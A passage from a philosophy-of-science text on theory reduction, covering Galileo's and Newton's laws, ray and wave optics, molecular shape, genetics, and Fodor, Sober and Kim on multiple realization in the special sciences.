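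So if T1 is chemistry, Mahner and Bunge are right. Schaffner could answer that molecular biology already includes a description of how cells divide. On that reading, the derivation needs less from A, but T1 includes a good deal of cell biology. The two sides can agree on every premise and still disagree about which premises belong to the reducing theory.

The premises about chromosomes do well on the informal tests. Walter Sutton watched chromosomes pair and separate in grasshopper cells in 1902, so breeding experiments are not the only evidence for these premises. They are also useful elsewhere, for example in explaining Down syndrome, which usually results when one pair of chromosomes fails to separate.

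The last premise, that nothing favours one member of the pair, is more troublesome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general form of the difficulty. The same molecular process often has different effects in different cells, and defenders of theory reduction, including Nagel and Schaffner, answer that one can add the cellular context to the premises as initial conditions. But a deduction then needs every feature of the context that makes a causal difference, including parts of the environment, and no biologist can supply such a list. One could avoid the list by assuming that nothing else interferes. If "interferes" means "makes the law of segregation false", this assumption is the trivial conditional again. It becomes a real premise only when biologists specify what would count as interference, for instance a difference in survival between the two kinds of sperm, and can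 check for it without counting offspring.

Barry Commoner, a biologist on the 1967 panel, thought the context ruled out the reduction. He pointed out that cells need a protein, DNA polymerase, to copy DNA, and that bacteria with a mutant polymerase produce altered DNA sequences. He inferred that genetic information comes partly from protein, and that the living cell is the simplest thing that can replicate. The first inference goes beyond the evidence, because a faulty polymerase introduces errors without encoding its own structure in the DNA. The experiments do support the weaker conclusion that deriving inheritance requires premises about the copying machinery as well as the DNA.

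### The shape of a molecule

Commoner also denied that physicists had reduced chemistry. Carbon forms four equal bonds that point to the corners of a tetrahedron. According to Holton and colleagues, he argued that quantum mechanics at first predicts only two bonds. Assuming that one electron moves to a higher energy state gives four, but three of these lie at right angles to one another and the fourth has no direction. The tetrahedron appears only after further adjustment, and he said chemists knew which adjustments to make because they already knew the answer. The demand for independent evidence is meant to rule out adjustments made for that reason. Nagel replied that Commoner's charge, if true, showed only that quantum theory had not yet succeeded, and Polanyi agreed with Nagel that the difficulty of a calculation has no bearing on whether a derivation is possible.

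Commoner also said that quantum mechanics does not predict structures that are not already known by other means, but within a few years this claim was untenable. In 1970 Charles Bender and Henry Schaefer calculated that methylene, a carbon atom with two hydrogens, is bent at about 135 degrees. Gerhard Herzberg, the leading authority on molecular spectra, had concluded from experiments that the molecule is straight. New experiments supported the calculation, and Herzberg changed his mind.

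A more principled objection remains. The chemist R. G. Woolley raised it in the 1970s, and the philosopher Robin Hendry later developed it. The full quantum equation for an isolated molecule depends only on which nuclei and electrons it contains. Ethanol and dimethyl ether molecules each contain two carbon nuclei, six hydrogen nuclei, one oxygen nucleus and 26 electrons, so they have the same equation. Yet ethanol boils at 78 °C and dimethyl ether at −24 °C. Whatever follows from the equation is true of both substances, so neither boiling point follows from it.

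Chemists get different molecular shapes with the Born–Oppenheimer approximation. They hold the nuclei still at chosen positions, calculate the energy of the electrons, and repeat this for other positions. Each local minimum in the resulting energies is a stable shape, and ethanol and dimethyl ether are two such minima for the same atoms. Woolley and Hendry object that the method assumes shape instead of deriving it, since it gives the nuclei definite positions from the start. In the exact lowest-energy state of an isolated hydrogen chloride molecule, no direction differs from any other, but chemists describe the molecule as having a hydrogen atom on one side of a chlorine atom.

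The objection succeeds against strong reduction, but "by hand" makes the procedure sound more arbitrary than it is. The chemist chooses to hold the nuclei still, but the calculation determines where the valleys are. The chemist also has an independent reason for this choice, because even the lightest nucleus, a proton, is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and moves much more slowly. Huggett and colleagues found the reasoning behind the method consistent and fully quantum mechanical.

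This doesn't explain why a real molecule sits in one valley. Part of the explanation is that quantum mechanics allows states other than the lowest-energy one, and a molecule that starts in one valley may stay there for a very long time. Ammonia is a flat pyramid that turns itself inside out about 24 billion times a second, so an isolated ammonia molecule has no lasting orientation of this kind. But in arsine, which has arsenic in place of nitrogen, the same process takes about two years by a textbook estimate. Molecules are also rarely isolated, and collisions with their surroundings suppress combinations of different shapes. Both explanations add something to the equation, the first an initial condition and the second a boundary condition in Roberts and Thébault's sense.

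Franklin and Vanessa Seifert have argued that the unexplained part is the measurement problem, the general puzzle of why quantum systems show one definite result when the equations allow combinations of several. If so, the gap is in the interpretation of quantum mechanics and gives no special reason to think chemistry is irreducible. This seems plausible for shape, though it means that the reduction depends on a solution to the measurement problem, and physicists have not agreed on one.

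### Whether particular facts count against a reduction

Polanyi concluded that the structure of living things transcends physics and chemistry, because laws do not determine the conditions under which they operate. For example, the laws of mechanics did not determine the slope down which Galileo rolled his balls, since he chose it himself. Similarly, the chemical forces in DNA allow its bases to occur in virtually any order with equal probability, just as the chemistry of ink allows any order of letters.

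Nagel agreed with Polanyi that boundary conditions cannot be derived from laws, but denied that living things therefore transcend physics. If an explanation had to derive its boundary conditions from laws, no one could explain anything, living or not. The path of a river depends on its banks as well as on the principles of hydrodynamics, yet few people conclude that rivers transcend physics. Polanyi granted that inanimate systems, including machines and parts of the atmosphere, can be irreducible in his sense. He said that living things differ in containing vastly more information per cubic centimetre, so the difference he described is one of amount rather than kind. His argument does establish that strong reduction to laws alone is rare everywhere.

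Strong reduction is rare even in the textbook cases. Newton's theory gives the acceleration in Galileo's law of fall as *GM*/*R*², where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* and *R* are the Earth's mass and radius. With 5.97 × 10²⁴ kilograms and 6.37 × 10⁶ metres, this comes to 9.8 metres per second squared. Newton's laws do not specify the Earth's mass or radius, and with the Moon's values the same formula gives 1.6. The reduction of Galileo's law to Newton's theory is therefore only weak under Definition 3.11.

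It would be odd to hold this against Newton. Earth's mass and radius are facts about a single planet, astronomers can check them in other ways, and the same value of *M* helps to predict the orbits of satellites. The derivation also shows why Galileo's law fails on the Moon, which the law itself could not show. A strong reduction is still possible if the conclusion includes the mass and radius as conditions, since Newton's theory entails that bodies accelerate at 9.8 m/s² near the surface of any planet with that mass and radius, if air and rotation are negligible.

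A general claim in A deserves more suspicion than a particular fact. If every gas has to satisfy some statistical assumption before the laws of heat follow, T1 may lack a law. The organization of the cell falls between the two, because it is common to a vast number of organisms, but largely through inheritance from common ancestors. Nagel urged the panel to distinguish whether physics and chemistry can explain how organisms work, given their present constitution, from whether they can explain how that constitution arose. Segregation could be reducible in the first sense, given the cell, even if nobody ever derives the cell's history.

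## When the lower-level theory corrects the higher-level one

Galileo's law of fall is slightly false. According to the law, a falling body accelerates at the same rate all the way down, whereas in Newton's theory gravity weakens with height. The law looked like a plain case of weak reduction because Newton's theory, with the Earth's mass and radius in A, yields an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared, but that figure holds only at one distance from the Earth's centre. Since true premises cannot entail a false conclusion, Newton's theory and A do not entail Galileo's law if they are true.

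Feyerabend (1962) argued in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* that this is normal when a broad theory comes to cover the domain of a narrower one. If he is right, many textbook examples are neither strong nor weak reductions under Definition 3.11.

### Galileo's law against Newton's theory

At height *h* the acceleration is *GM*/(*R* + *h*)². The Earth's radius is 6,371 kilometres, so one kilometre up the acceleration is smaller by a factor of (6371/6372)², or about 0.03%. If we ignore air and the Earth's rotation, as Feyerabend does, a stone dropped from one kilometre would land after 14.27 seconds at constant ground-level acceleration. In Newton's theory the fall takes longer by a fraction of about 5*h*/6*R*, or 1.9 milliseconds. From a 50-metre tower the difference is about 20 microseconds. Galileo, who timed rolling balls by weighing the water that ran out of a vessel, could not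 have detected it.

Feyerabend pointed out that as long as the height of the fall is not zero, Newton's theory entails a law that is inconsistent with Galileo's, although Galileo could not have told the two laws apart by his experiments. Deriving Galileo's law exactly requires a "patently false" description of the Earth's surroundings.

Such a description is easy to find. For example, A could describe the Earth as an infinite flat slab of rock. Newton's theory entails that gravity above the slab is equally strong at every height, and that it is 9.8 metres per second squared if the slab has the Earth's average density and is about 4,250 kilometres thick. This description is consistent with Newton's laws and makes Galileo's law follow exactly, so it gives a weak reduction under a literal reading of Definition 3.11. The reduction is worthless because the same premises imply that the Moon accelerates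 towards us at about 3,600 times its actual rate.

Feyerabend considered the obvious reply, that everybody knows explanations are approximate, and rejected it. He argued that deducibility was the core of Nagel's and Hempel's accounts, so dropping it means giving them up, and that "by approximation" is too vague to take its place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel answered in 1970 that the auxiliary assumptions can include approximations. As it stands, this answer does not quite work, because an approximation in A is either a false premise, like the slab, or a true statement about the size of an error, and no true statement about an error will yield Galileo's law exactly.

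Newton's theory and the facts about the Earth entail that Galileo's law is nearly right. For example, they entail that the acceleration of a falling body stays between 9.817 and 9.820 m/s² throughout the first kilometre above the ground. Butterfield thinks that what matters in a reduction is being able to deduce that the higher-level theory is approximately true and to calculate how good the approximation is.

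Feyerabend concluded more broadly that we should expect successful theories to conflict. Measurements have a margin of error and cover only some cases, so incompatible theories can fit the same data. He regarded lasting agreement among theories as "an alarming sign" that nobody was producing new ideas. This is a good argument against making consistency with the old theory a condition for accepting a new one, but it has less force against asking afterwards how much of the old theory survives.

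### Rays from waves

Mahner and Bunge's own example of a strong reduction was ray optics, which they held to follow from wave optics and definitions. Let *u* be the strength of a light wave with wavelength *λ* in a material of refractive index *n*, the factor by which the material slows light. Write *k* for 2*π*/*λ*. In its simplest form, wave optics requires that

∇²*u* + *k*²*n*²*u* = 0

The standard short-wavelength derivation then runs as follows:

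1. Write *u* as *R*e^(*ikS*), where *R* is the amplitude of the wave and *S* fixes its phase (D).
2. Substitute this into the wave equation. The real part gives |∇*S*|² = *n*² + ∇²*R*/(*k*²*R*) (T1).
3. Define a ray as a line that crosses the surfaces of constant *S* at right angles (D).
4. Drop the last term in step 2, which leaves |∇*S*|² = *n*².
5. The rays then obey d(*n* d**r**/d*s*)/d*s* = ∇*n*, where **r** is the position and *s* the distance along the ray. Where *n* is constant the rays are straight, and where light passes from air into glass they bend by the usual law of refraction.

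Step 4 is neither a definition nor a consequence of wave optics. If the amplitude varies over distances of about *L*, the dropped term is about (*λ*/2*πL*)². For green light of 500 nanometres and an *L* of one millimetre, that is six billionths. But no light has a wavelength of zero, and sometimes the term matters. When parallel green light passes through a slit a tenth of a millimetre wide, it makes a central band two centimetres wide on a wall two metres away. Ray optics implies a strip only as wide as the slit. *Field structures and singularities in subwavelength optics* (2024) treats ray optics as only an approximate solution of Maxwell's equations, valid when the field varies over distances much larger than the wavelength.

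So on a strict reading of Definition 3.11, ray optics is not strongly reducible to wave optics. Adding the premise "the last term is zero" to A would make the derivation exact, but that premise is true only in special cases, such as a wave with the same amplitude throughout space.

Mahner and Bunge can still keep much of their verdict. If *L*² is defined as *R*/|∇²*R*|, step 2 entails that |∇*S*|² differs from *n*² by exactly (*λ*/2*πL*)², without any assumption about the world beyond wave optics. Showing that a small error in this equation leads to only a small error in a ray's path takes more mathematics. But the example suggests that a corrected ray optics can be strongly reducible even though the original is not.

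### Deriving a corrected theory

Schaffner proposed in 1967 that what T1 entails is often a corrected theory, T2*, and that this is enough for a reduction if T2* is close to T2. He also required T2* to predict more accurately than T2 in almost all cases, to indicate why T2 was wrong, and to make clear why it worked as well as it did. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann later gave auxiliary assumptions a larger part in this model. Tešić, in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*, sets out their version in three steps:

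1. Add boundary conditions and other auxiliary assumptions to T1, and derive a restricted version of it, T1*.
2. Use bridge principles to replace terms of T1* with terms of T2. The result is T2*.
3. Show that T2* is strongly analogous to T2.

For Galileo's law, step 1 applies Newton's theory to a sphere with the Earth's mass and radius. Step 2 is not needed, because the two theories share their vocabulary. Step 3 compares *GM*/(*R* + *h*)² with a constant. For the gas law, step 3 is not needed, because T2* and T2 are the same.

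The explanation of how light reflects uses all three steps. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel found laws for how much light a surface reflects at each angle and polarization. The bridge principle identifies the vibrating quantity in his theory with the electric field. Maxwell's equations then give formulas that contain the magnetic permeabilities of the two materials, which Fresnel's laws do not. For air and glass the ratio of the permeabilities is 1 to within a few parts in 100,000, so Fresnel's laws are very nearly right. According to the corrected formulas, his laws would fail for a material that responds strongly to the magnetic part of light.

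Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues require that the auxiliary assumptions not entail T2 on their own and not be foreign to T1's concepts. The sham premise "if T1, then U" meets both conditions, so we still need to require independent evidence.

They see consistency and confirmation as the main aims of reduction. They seem right about confirmation, because Galileo's measurements fit T2* as well as T2 and so lend some support to Newton's theory. The argument for consistency, as Tešić reports it, is that deducing T2* from T1 and the other premises makes the two theories consistent, but this applies only to T1 and T2*. Newton's theory, together with the facts about the Earth, contradicts Galileo's law as much after the reduction as before, though we now know where the two disagree and by how much.

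### How close is close enough

The model depends heavily on what "strongly analogous" means. Tešić reports that Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues require T2* to share all the essential terms of T2 and to be at least as empirically adequate as T2. Sahotra Sarkar has complained that the notion is still too vague to characterise reduction.

Ptolemy's theory of the Sun's motion shows what the two conditions leave open. In it, the Sun moves at a steady rate around a circle whose centre lies slightly to one side of the Earth. With well-chosen numbers, this gives the Sun's direction to within about an arcminute of what Newton's theory implies. Both theories have terms for the Sun, the Earth and directions in the sky, and Newton's is more accurate. It is reasonable to say that Newton's theory reduces Ptolemy's rule for locating the Sun in the sky, and the derivation explains why a navigator can trust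 the rule. But Newton's theory surely doesn't reduce the claim that the Sun travels around a stationary Earth. Whether it reduces Ptolemy's theory therefore depends on which sentences one counts as T2 and which of its terms one calls essential, and the model leaves both to judgement.

Butterfield denies that we need, or should expect, a general account of closeness. This seems right, as long as each reduction comes with a range and an error. The claim that Galileo's law is approximately true is vague until we add that the law is wrong by at most 0.032% within a kilometre of the ground. Feyerabend thought that approximation contains an essentially subjective element, and someone does have to choose the tolerance. A builder can ignore 0.03% of gravity, but a geologist who looks for ore by measuring tiny changes in gravity cannot. Once they have chosen a tolerance, they can calculate whether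 Galileo's law is good enough for them.

Some philosophers have tried to define closeness mathematically for whole theories. The structuralist school of Wolfgang Balzer, Ulises Moulines and Joseph Sneed treats theories as classes of models, and others have since used topology, the branch of mathematics that makes nearness precise. Such definitions allow exact statements about approximation, but they probably don't remove the need for judgement, because someone still has to decide which differences between models count as small.

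### Between keeping a theory and replacing it

If closeness comes in degrees, reduction may too. Schaffner extended his model in 1977 to cover replacement, and Clifford Hooker, Paul and Patricia Churchland and John Bickle built on it. Endicott's *Reinforcing the Three 'R's* describes the resulting range. At one end, T2* closely resembles T2 and scientists still believe in the things T2 describes, such as light waves. At the other, the resemblance is so poor that they stop believing in them, as happened with phlogiston. Paul Churchland compared reduction to translation, which may be "smooth, or bumpy, or anywhere in between".

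The gene is an intermediate case. Until the late 1950s, geneticists typically defined it in three ways: as the smallest stretch of chromosome that can mutate, as the smallest that can recombine with its partner, and as the stretch responsible for a trait. These turned out to be different stretches of DNA, which geneticists called mutons, recons and cistrons. Only cistrons do roughly what Mendel's genes were supposed to do. Molecular biology therefore yields a revised genetics, and whether to say that the revision kept the gene or replaced it is a matter of taste.

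Hooker and the Churchlands require T2* to use only T1's vocabulary, which Schaffner did not. On their view, the counterpart of the gas law is *pV* = 2*E*/3, and the link to temperature belongs to the comparison between T2* and T2. The derivation then needs no bridge principles, so D is empty. Endicott finds this condition too strict, because scientists often develop a corrected theory with concepts from both T1 and T2. Where we place the link matters little for telling weak from strong reduction, as long as we count it, because calling a doubtful bridge principle an analogy does not make it less doubtful.

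### Nickles's two relations

Nickles contrasted the philosophers' and the physicists' uses of "reduces to" and assigned them to different cases. Nagel's relation suits theories that describe the same things at different levels, such as thermodynamics and statistical mechanics. The physicists' relation suits a theory and its successor, where applying some operation, often a limit, to the newer theory T1 yields the older theory T2. Nickles required the operation to make physical sense. For example, letting the speed of light grow to infinity turns relativistic formulas into Newton's, but the speed of light is a constant, so the limit should be read as saying that the speeds of objects such as footballs and rockets are small compared with it.

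The two relations can be combined, as Nickles pointed out: T1 entails T2*, and T2* approaches T2 in a limit. For example, Newton's theory and the facts about the Earth entail the acceleration *GM*/(*R* + *h*)², which approaches Galileo's constant acceleration as *h*/*R* shrinks towards zero. Where such a limit exists, it gives "strongly analogous" a definite meaning.

Robertson and Wilson (2023), in *Theoretical Relicts*, call the relation between a theory and its successor horizontal reduction, and the relation between levels vertical reduction. They hold that only horizontal reduction involves approximation. They argue that one can often turn a horizontal reduction into a vertical one by reading the old theory as a more abstract description with a restricted domain. Galileo's law can illustrate this. "Within a kilometre of the ground, the acceleration rounded to one decimal place is 9.8"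 is exactly true of a non-rotating Earth, and it follows from Newton's theory with the Earth's mass and radius in A. Robertson and Wilson would keep light rays on similar grounds, if ray optics, read in this way, still provides distinctive explanations.

Nickles denied that a successor explains the theory it supersedes. Crowther disagrees in *Another 100 Years of Quantum Interpretation?* (2025), because the successor at least explains why the older theory succeeded.

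### Limits that break down

Batterman (1995), in *Theories between theories*, argues that the limit linking relativity to Newton's mechanics is well behaved, but the limit linking waves to rays is singular. As a body's speed falls, its relativistic momentum approaches *mv*. But as *λ* shrinks, the value of the wave cos(2*πx*/*λ*) at a fixed point *x* keeps swinging between −1 and 1, so there is no limiting wave that could be the ray. Batterman concludes that a third theory, "catastrophe optics", describes the region between wave and ray optics.

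Even when a wave has no limit as its wavelength *λ* shrinks, its average energy can have one. *From the two notions of paradigm and reduction between theories* (2020) considers a wave whose energy, averaged over time, is 2cos²(2*πx*/*λ*) in suitable units. Two equal beams that meet head-on make such a wave. This expression also has no limit as *λ* shrinks, but its average over space approaches 1, the sum of the energies the two beams carry separately, as ray optics requires. Taking the limit is unnecessary, because for green light and a detector one millimetre wide, the average is within 0.008% of 1 at the actual wavelength.

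The rainbow is a harder case. Rays that enter a raindrop and reflect once inside it bunch together as they leave, forming a caustic at about 42 degrees from the point opposite the Sun, an angle Descartes first calculated. Ray optics implies that the light at the caustic is infinitely bright, but in wave optics the brightness stays finite. George Biddell Airy worked out the wave pattern, which has a bright peak and a series of fringes whose spacing shrinks as *λ*^(2/3), where *λ* is the wavelength. *Emergence* (2025) lists caustics as an example of irreducibility, because the infinite brightness occurs only in the limit of zero wavelength and is absent from the wave theory.

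Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, replies to Batterman by distinguishing the limit of a sequence of values from the value at the limit. For example, stairs that climb from one corner of a unit square to the opposite corner have a total length of 2, however many steps there are. As the steps shrink, the staircase approaches the diagonal, but its length stays at 2, while the diagonal's length is about 1.41. This mismatch does not make any actual staircase mysterious. Other quantities, such as the area under the stairs, do approach their values for the diagonal.

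Butterfield claims that in such cases one can deduce strikingly new behaviour by taking a limit, which is how he reconciles emergence with reduction. He also claims that a weaker form of the behaviour appears before the limit, as in the magnet's steepening curve, and that only this weaker form is physically real. He sets ray optics aside as too complex and argues from four other examples, including phase transitions, but the rainbow seems to fit. The brightness at Airy's peak grows as *λ*^(−1/3), so halving the wavelength makes the peak about 26% brighter and 37% narrower. The peak is never infinite, and ordinary raindrops in visible light already produce a bright bow near 42 degrees. The infinity is an error in ray optics, and it would count against wave optics if wave optics entailed it.

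Rosaler (2015), in *"Formal" vs. "Empirical" Approaches to Quantum-Classical Reduction*, reaches a similar verdict about quantum and classical mechanics. Formal reduction requires T2 to be a special or limiting case of T1. Empirical reduction requires only that T1 describe, at least as precisely, every real system that T2 describes well. Singular limits may block formal reduction, but Rosaler finds little reason to think they block empirical reduction. He adds that mathematicians define limits for functions and sets, so it isn't clear what the limit of a whole theory would be. However, empirical reduction alone is close to Kemeny and Oppenheim's condition and, like it, gives no reason to rely on T2.

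Batterman has since withdrawn some of his stronger wording. Butterfield quotes him as admitting that he spoke "rather sloppily of genuine physical singularities" and now preferring to speak of a qualitative change at a given scale. His point about method still stands. Physicists find the bright peak by first locating the caustic in ray optics, and they wouldn't know to look there from the wave equation alone. Ray optics is therefore hard to do without, but Airy's pattern is still a consequence of the wave theory.

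### Weak and strong reduction of T2*

Definition 3.11 applies unchanged to a corrected theory, with T2* replacing T2. The comparison between T2* and T2 is not a premise of the derivation, so it belongs to neither D nor A. Each case therefore also needs a separate verdict on how far T2* is from T2.

| T2 | T2* | Reduction of T2* | Distance from T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo's law of fall | Acceleration of *GM*/(*R* + *h*)² | Weak: the Earth's mass and radius | 0.03% at one kilometre |
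| The ray equation of step 4 | The same equation with its error term | Strong | Six billionths if *L* is one millimetre, large behind a narrow slit |
| Fresnel's laws of reflection | Formulas that include magnetic permeability | Weak: how the materials respond to light | A few parts in 100,000 for glass in air |

How strongly a theory is reduced is independent of how accurate it is. Ray optics has a stronger reduction than Galileo's law, but it is much less accurate behind a narrow slit than Galileo's law is near the ground.

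One can often move an error from the conclusion to the premises. The derivation of the gas law assumed that molecules are tiny and exert forces only on impact, which is slightly false, and it produced the law exactly. Premises that describe molecules more realistically are closer to the truth, and they yield a corrected law, which for nitrogen at room temperature and one atmosphere differs from the original by a few hundredths of a percent. The corrected law is usually better to derive, because it lets us calculate how far off the original is.

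When T1 corrects T2, an observation that refutes T2 may not count against T1 and may even support it, even if the reduction of T2* is strong. For example, a sufficiently precise measurement of falling bodies would support Newton's theory.

Chains of reductions also become less reliable, because something that follows from T2 need not follow from T2*, however close the two are over the range anyone has checked. Galileo's law implies that whatever goes up comes down. Ignoring air resistance, it predicts that a projectile fired straight up at 11.2 kilometres per second would stop at a height of 6,371 kilometres and fall back, whereas in Newton's theory the projectile never returns.

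## Multiple realization and the laws of the special sciences

The temperature of a gas has a single counterpart in the kinetic theory, but many terms of biology, psychology and economics have no such counterpart at a lower level. Money, for example, can consist of shells, coins, paper or entries in a bank's computer. Philosophers use the term multiple realization for cases where different lower-level states produce, or realize, the same higher-level property in different systems. Many have concluded from it that the special sciences (all sciences except basic physics) do not reduce to physics.

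### Fodor's argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*. His example is Gresham's law in economics, according to which people hoard the better of two kinds of money if both have the same face value but one is made of more valuable material. If we write such a law as "every S1 event brings about an S2 event", his argument runs as follows:

1. To reduce the law to physics, one needs a physical law, "every P1 event brings about a P2 event", and two bridge laws. These state that an event is S1 exactly when it is P1, and S2 exactly when it is P2.
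2. Laws connect natural kinds, which are roughly the categories that a science generalizes about.
3. Events of one higher-level kind often belong to no single physical kind.
4. Joining unlike physical kinds with "or" does not produce another natural kind.
5. So the bridge laws do not exist, and the law does not reduce.

Premise 2 excludes categories such as "things moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower", which many events fit but no science has laws about. To support premise 3, Fodor points out that people pay with strings of shell beads, dollar bills and signed cheques. An immortal physicist could list every payment in history in physical terms, but a bridge law would also have to cover every payment that anyone could have made.

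Fodor accepted that each payment is a physical event. He called this view token physicalism and distinguished it from type physicalism, the stronger view that every property mentioned in a scientific law is a physical property.

Premise 1 requires more than entailment. Definition 3.11 does not require the sentences in D to be laws of nature or their terms to name natural kinds. Fodor acknowledged that many philosophers of science hold a weaker reductionism than the one he attacked, but he suspected that many of the weaker versions have the same basic defect.

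### Deriving a law through a disjunction

Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, replies that a disjunction, a statement joined by "or", is no obstacle to a derivation. His point is easiest to see with few realizers. Human blood carries oxygen with haemoglobin, a protein that contains iron, and octopus blood carries it with haemocyanin, which contains copper. Both hold oxygen less tightly in more acidic blood, which helps hard-working muscles because they make the blood around them acidic. Suppose for now that these are the only two oxygen carriers. Then:

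1. Human haemoglobin holds oxygen less tightly in more acidic blood, and so does octopus haemocyanin (T1).
2. So anything that is one or the other holds oxygen less tightly in more acidic blood.
3. Something is an oxygen carrier exactly when it is one or the other (the bridge).
4. Therefore every oxygen carrier holds oxygen less tightly in more acidic blood (T2).

Fodor had already granted that such arguments are valid, but he denied that line 2 is a law. In his example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat. But he did not think it a law that either sunlight on plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat. He admitted that nobody is forced to agree. But he thought that anyone who disagrees can no longer define natural kinds as the categories that appear in laws, and he had no other definition to offer.

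Sober answers that this consequence is a reason to wish the claim true, not evidence for it. He also questions whether laws cannot be disjunctive. The law that water boils above 100 °C covers 101 degrees, 102 degrees and so on, and "above 100 °C" is only a short name for that list. Fodor later allowed a disjunction in a bridge law if it also appears in laws at its own level. The list of temperatures meets this condition, but the list of payments presumably does not. Butterfield considers Sober's refutation decisive.

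Sober is right about entailment. Fodor's argument has more force if T2 contains the claim that its generalizations are laws, because T1 must then entail that claim too. Sober thinks T1 does, since a conclusion is physically necessary if all the premises are. Fodor would reply that a law must be more than physically necessary. Deriving T2's generalizations will not settle this dispute, which is about what a law is.

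### What the disjunction adds to the premises

Line 3 of the derivation is an empirical claim, not a definition. "Oxygen carrier" does not mean "haemoglobin or haemocyanin", and some marine worms use a third protein, haemerythrin. The claim that a list of realizers is complete is also empirical, so it belongs in A. Multiple realization therefore does not prevent a reduction, but it tends to make the reduction weak.

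Some of Fodor's defenders say that the list of realizers is open-ended. Sober replies that this changes the argument, which no longer rests on multiple realization alone. If "open-ended" means only that nobody yet knows all the realizers, then open-endedness does not affect what is derivable in principle.

Deriving any one law requires only one direction of each bridge principle. To derive "every P is Q", one needs the premises that every P is on the list of P's realizers and that everything on the list of Q's realizers is Q, but not the converse of either. A theory of pain needs both directions, because pain is the effect in one law (injury causes pain) and the cause in another (pain causes avoidance). This fits a footnote, discussed by Endicott, in which Nagel says that one-way links will not in general allow the whole of the reduced science to be deduced.

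Deriving a statistical law takes a further premise about how common each realizer is. Sober imagines that cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens. Suppose the first gives lung cancer to 20% of the smokers who inhale it, the second to 10%, and three-quarters of smokers inhale the first. The rate among all smokers is then 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 10% = 17.5%. If manufacturers switched entirely to the second, the rate would fall to 10% without any change in the laws of biology. Neither T1 nor the definitions entail how common each carcinogen is, so that premise goes into A. Sober doubts that such an average is a law if laws have to hold at all times.

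### Reducing one kind of system at a time

Another reply is to reduce human pain, octopus pain and reptile pain separately. Butterfield traces this idea of local reduction to Thomas Nagel in 1965. Jaegwon Kim, its most persistent defender, argues in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992) that multiple realization itself implies local bridge laws. Anything in pain has some type of physical structure, and for systems of that type there is a physical state that occurs exactly when pain does. An engineer building a machine with a given psychology would need such a state to control when the machine was in pain.

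Fodor thought that dividing kinds in this way loses the generalizations that the special sciences are meant to provide. Economics would have a separate law for each physical form of money and none about money in general. But the general law follows from the local laws and the premise that they cover every case. Sober's derivation has the same form and also assumes completeness. Local reduction therefore loses the general law only if that assumption is false or unjustified.

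Realizers can also vary within a single system. Some people recover their speech after a stroke by using other areas of the brain, and some language models compensate when researchers disable a component. Kim deals with this by allowing disjunctions within one type of structure. One could also narrow the type to one individual at one time, but Endicott objects that such narrow terms hardly differ from names for particular events, and science needs terms that generalize.

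Endicott proposes to count token reduction as a partial reduction. It identifies each particular higher-level event with a particular lower-level event, without matching their kinds. This supports the ontological claim that nothing exists beyond the physical, but it contributes little to epistemological reduction. No law about payments follows from the fact that one payment was a certain movement of paper and another a certain electrical signal. Endicott also warns that a particular in a higher-level science may not correspond to a particular in a lower-level one. The American labour force of 2006 is a particular thing in economics, but it would not be singled out as one in chemistry or physics.

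### Kim's functional model

In his 1992 paper, Kim describes the idea that a mental property is a second-order property, which means the property of having some physical property or other that meets certain conditions. He later built a model of reduction on this idea, notably in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). It has three steps:

1. Define the higher-level property by its causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects.
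2. Find what fills that role in each kind of system.
3. Use the lower-level theory to explain how the filler does so.

The role of an oxygen carrier is to bind oxygen where it is plentiful and release it where it is scarce. Biochemists have found that haemoglobin fills this role in humans and haemocyanin fills it in octopuses, and they can explain how each molecule does so. Lewis's argument needed a single filler for each role, but Kim's model allows several.

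The model also improves on the disjunctive bridge because its definition gives what biologists mean by "oxygen carrier" and covers undiscovered carriers. T1 and the definition can therefore entail that haemoglobin is an oxygen carrier without a complete list of carriers.

But the model is less useful for deriving laws. If pain is by definition a state that injury causes and that makes animals avoid its source, the law that pain causes avoidance follows almost immediately, because the definition includes it. The law about acidic blood was not part of the role, so deriving it still requires either a complete list of fillers or a lower-level law that covers every possible filler. Kim himself thought that one can define beliefs and desires by their roles, but not the way pain feels.

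### Whether the realizers have anything in common

Kim also used multiple realization to argue against Fodor. *Nonreductive Physicalism* describes his example of jade, a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Testing a thousand pieces of jadeite gives no reason to expect the same result from nephrite, so jade is a poor subject for laws. If the realizers of pain differ as much as Fodor claimed, pain should be a poor subject for laws too. Kim concluded that psychological kinds would then be "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". McClamrock quotes and rejects this conclusion in *Emergence Unscathed*.

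Sober's discussion of evidence supports one step in Kim's argument. If we know that being in pain and being in one of the listed physical states always go together as a matter of law, any probabilistic theory of evidence treats them alike. Fodor therefore cannot easily hold that observations support laws about pain but not laws about the disjunction of those states. Kim infers that observations support neither kind of law, but Sober sees no reason why they can't support both.

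Fodor replied to Kim in 1997, and Loewer quotes the main passages of the reply in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* (2009). Fodor argued that the existence of the special sciences is evidence that very different mechanisms can produce the same reliable regularities. He added, "I admit that I don't know why."

Loewer distinguishes two ways of understanding the independence that Fodor claimed for the special sciences. On the first, physics does not determine which of their generalizations are laws. On the second, it does, but the special sciences have their own concepts and evidence. A biologist can have good evidence for Mendel's laws without knowing how physics makes them true. Loewer thinks Fodor held the first view, which Loewer finds immensely implausible. The second is much more plausible, but it is no objection to reduction as entailment, because T1 can entail a law that scientists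 discovered without deriving it from T1.

It is also unclear how different the realizers are. According to *Multiple Realizability* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, memory is probably multiply realizable and water is not. Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that many supposed cases face a dilemma. If two realizers differ only in ways that do not affect what they do, they are hardly different realizers, but if the differences do affect what they do, they may have few laws in common. Rosenberg replied to him in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* (2001). One reason to expect multiple realization in biology is that natural selection favours whatever has useful effects, regardless of its structure.

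The evidence from brains is mixed:

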